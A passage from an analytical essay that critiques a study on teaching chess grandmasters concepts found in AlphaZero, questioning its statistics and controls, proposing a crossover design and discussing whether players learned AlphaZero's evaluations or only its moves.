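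That standard error looks too small. The changes are whole numbers that add up to 11 puzzles, with eight rises, three ties and two falls, and for any such set the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. Some improvement probably took place, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests. For a single concept, chance alone would typically change the score by one or two puzzles between two sets of four. One grandmaster's rise from none to two out of four on a concept the paper discusses in detail is therefore no evidence of improvement by itself.

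The study also lacked the comparison that had made the network results convincing. No grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, and none took the second test without studying solutions first. The grandmasters may have done better on the second test because they had become used to the format, or because they had learned to distrust the natural move. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* mentions the second possibility, but argues that players at this level routinely look for unusual ideas anyway. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, since the researchers divided the puzzles at random into small sets. Each grandmaster worked on different concepts, so nobody can compare two of them on the same concept.

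A crossover design would deal with most of these problems while still teaching every grandmaster a concept. Half the participants would study concept A and half concept B, and all would take both tests before and after. Better concentration, practice and a general suspicion of natural moves would raise both scores, but only knowledge of the studied concept would raise its score more than the other. The result would still be uncertain with four participants, but more people could take part if the study included players slightly below the very top.

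### Moves and evaluations

The puzzle scores measure how often a grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move for an acceptable reason. The players were not asked who stood better, so the scores do not show how far they agreed with AlphaZero about that. In one example, White's queen and rooks are aimed at an exposed king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to White's first rank and moves the pieces to the other side of the board. According to the paper, this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. A player who captures the pawn presumably also thinks White is better, and so may agree with AlphaZero about the position while choosing a different plan.

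In another puzzle, the disagreement about a move probably does come from a disagreement about evaluation. The grandmaster placed a bishop on its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first put it on g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn on h6, and then retreated to e3, apparently losing time. The pawn's position matters several moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White is better after this sacrifice because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and without that pawn move the sacrifice loses. To choose AlphaZero's move for the right reason, a player has to foresee the position after the sacrifice and judge that White is better despite the lost material.

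The grandmasters' answers were graded against AlphaZero's own choices, so the rise from 25% to 47% shows only that they agreed with AlphaZero more often. An independent program would need to confirm the moves to show that the grandmasters had become better judges. Not every difference is a human mistake, either. The paper notes that people may choose moves that exploit an opponent's lack of time or energy.

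### Learning a concept from examples

Counting disagreements cannot show whether a network's unusual choices follow a pattern that people could learn. A choice might be an accident of the network's training. Grandmasters could memorise such a choice, but it would not help them with positions they had never seen. If further experiments confirmed that grandmasters improved on new puzzles for the same concept by more than other training produced, this would mean that the examples shared a regularity and that people could recognise it, even though the concept had been missing from human practice.

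It would remain unclear whether the players had learned the same concept as AlphaZero. The grandmasters called some of the ideas unnatural but usually understood them after seeing the moves, and the paper describes the solutions as unexpected combinations of known principles. A player could improve by adopting a broad rule, such as considering slow regrouping moves even during an attack, even if the vector in the network represents something narrower. Puzzles where the rule and the vector lead to different moves would test which of the two the players had learned.

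Failure to learn a concept would be harder to interpret, because the grandmasters saw only four examples of each and had limited time, whereas the student networks went through their examples 50 times. The grandmasters might still learn the concept from more examples, or if they could try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies, as the researchers suggest.

The same procedure could test evaluations if grandmasters rated positions before and after the lessons instead of choosing moves. The positions would include some to which the concept does not apply. If the grandmasters had learned how AlphaZero evaluates positions where the concept applies, their ratings should move towards its raw values in those positions and stay about the same in the others. The queen sacrifice already provides a suitable pair of positions, one with the black pawn on h6 and one with the pawn still on h7. White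 has given up the same material in both, but according to AlphaZero's analysis White is better in the first and lost in the second. A grandmaster who rated both as lost before the lessons and only the second as lost afterwards would have changed their evaluation as well as their choice of move.
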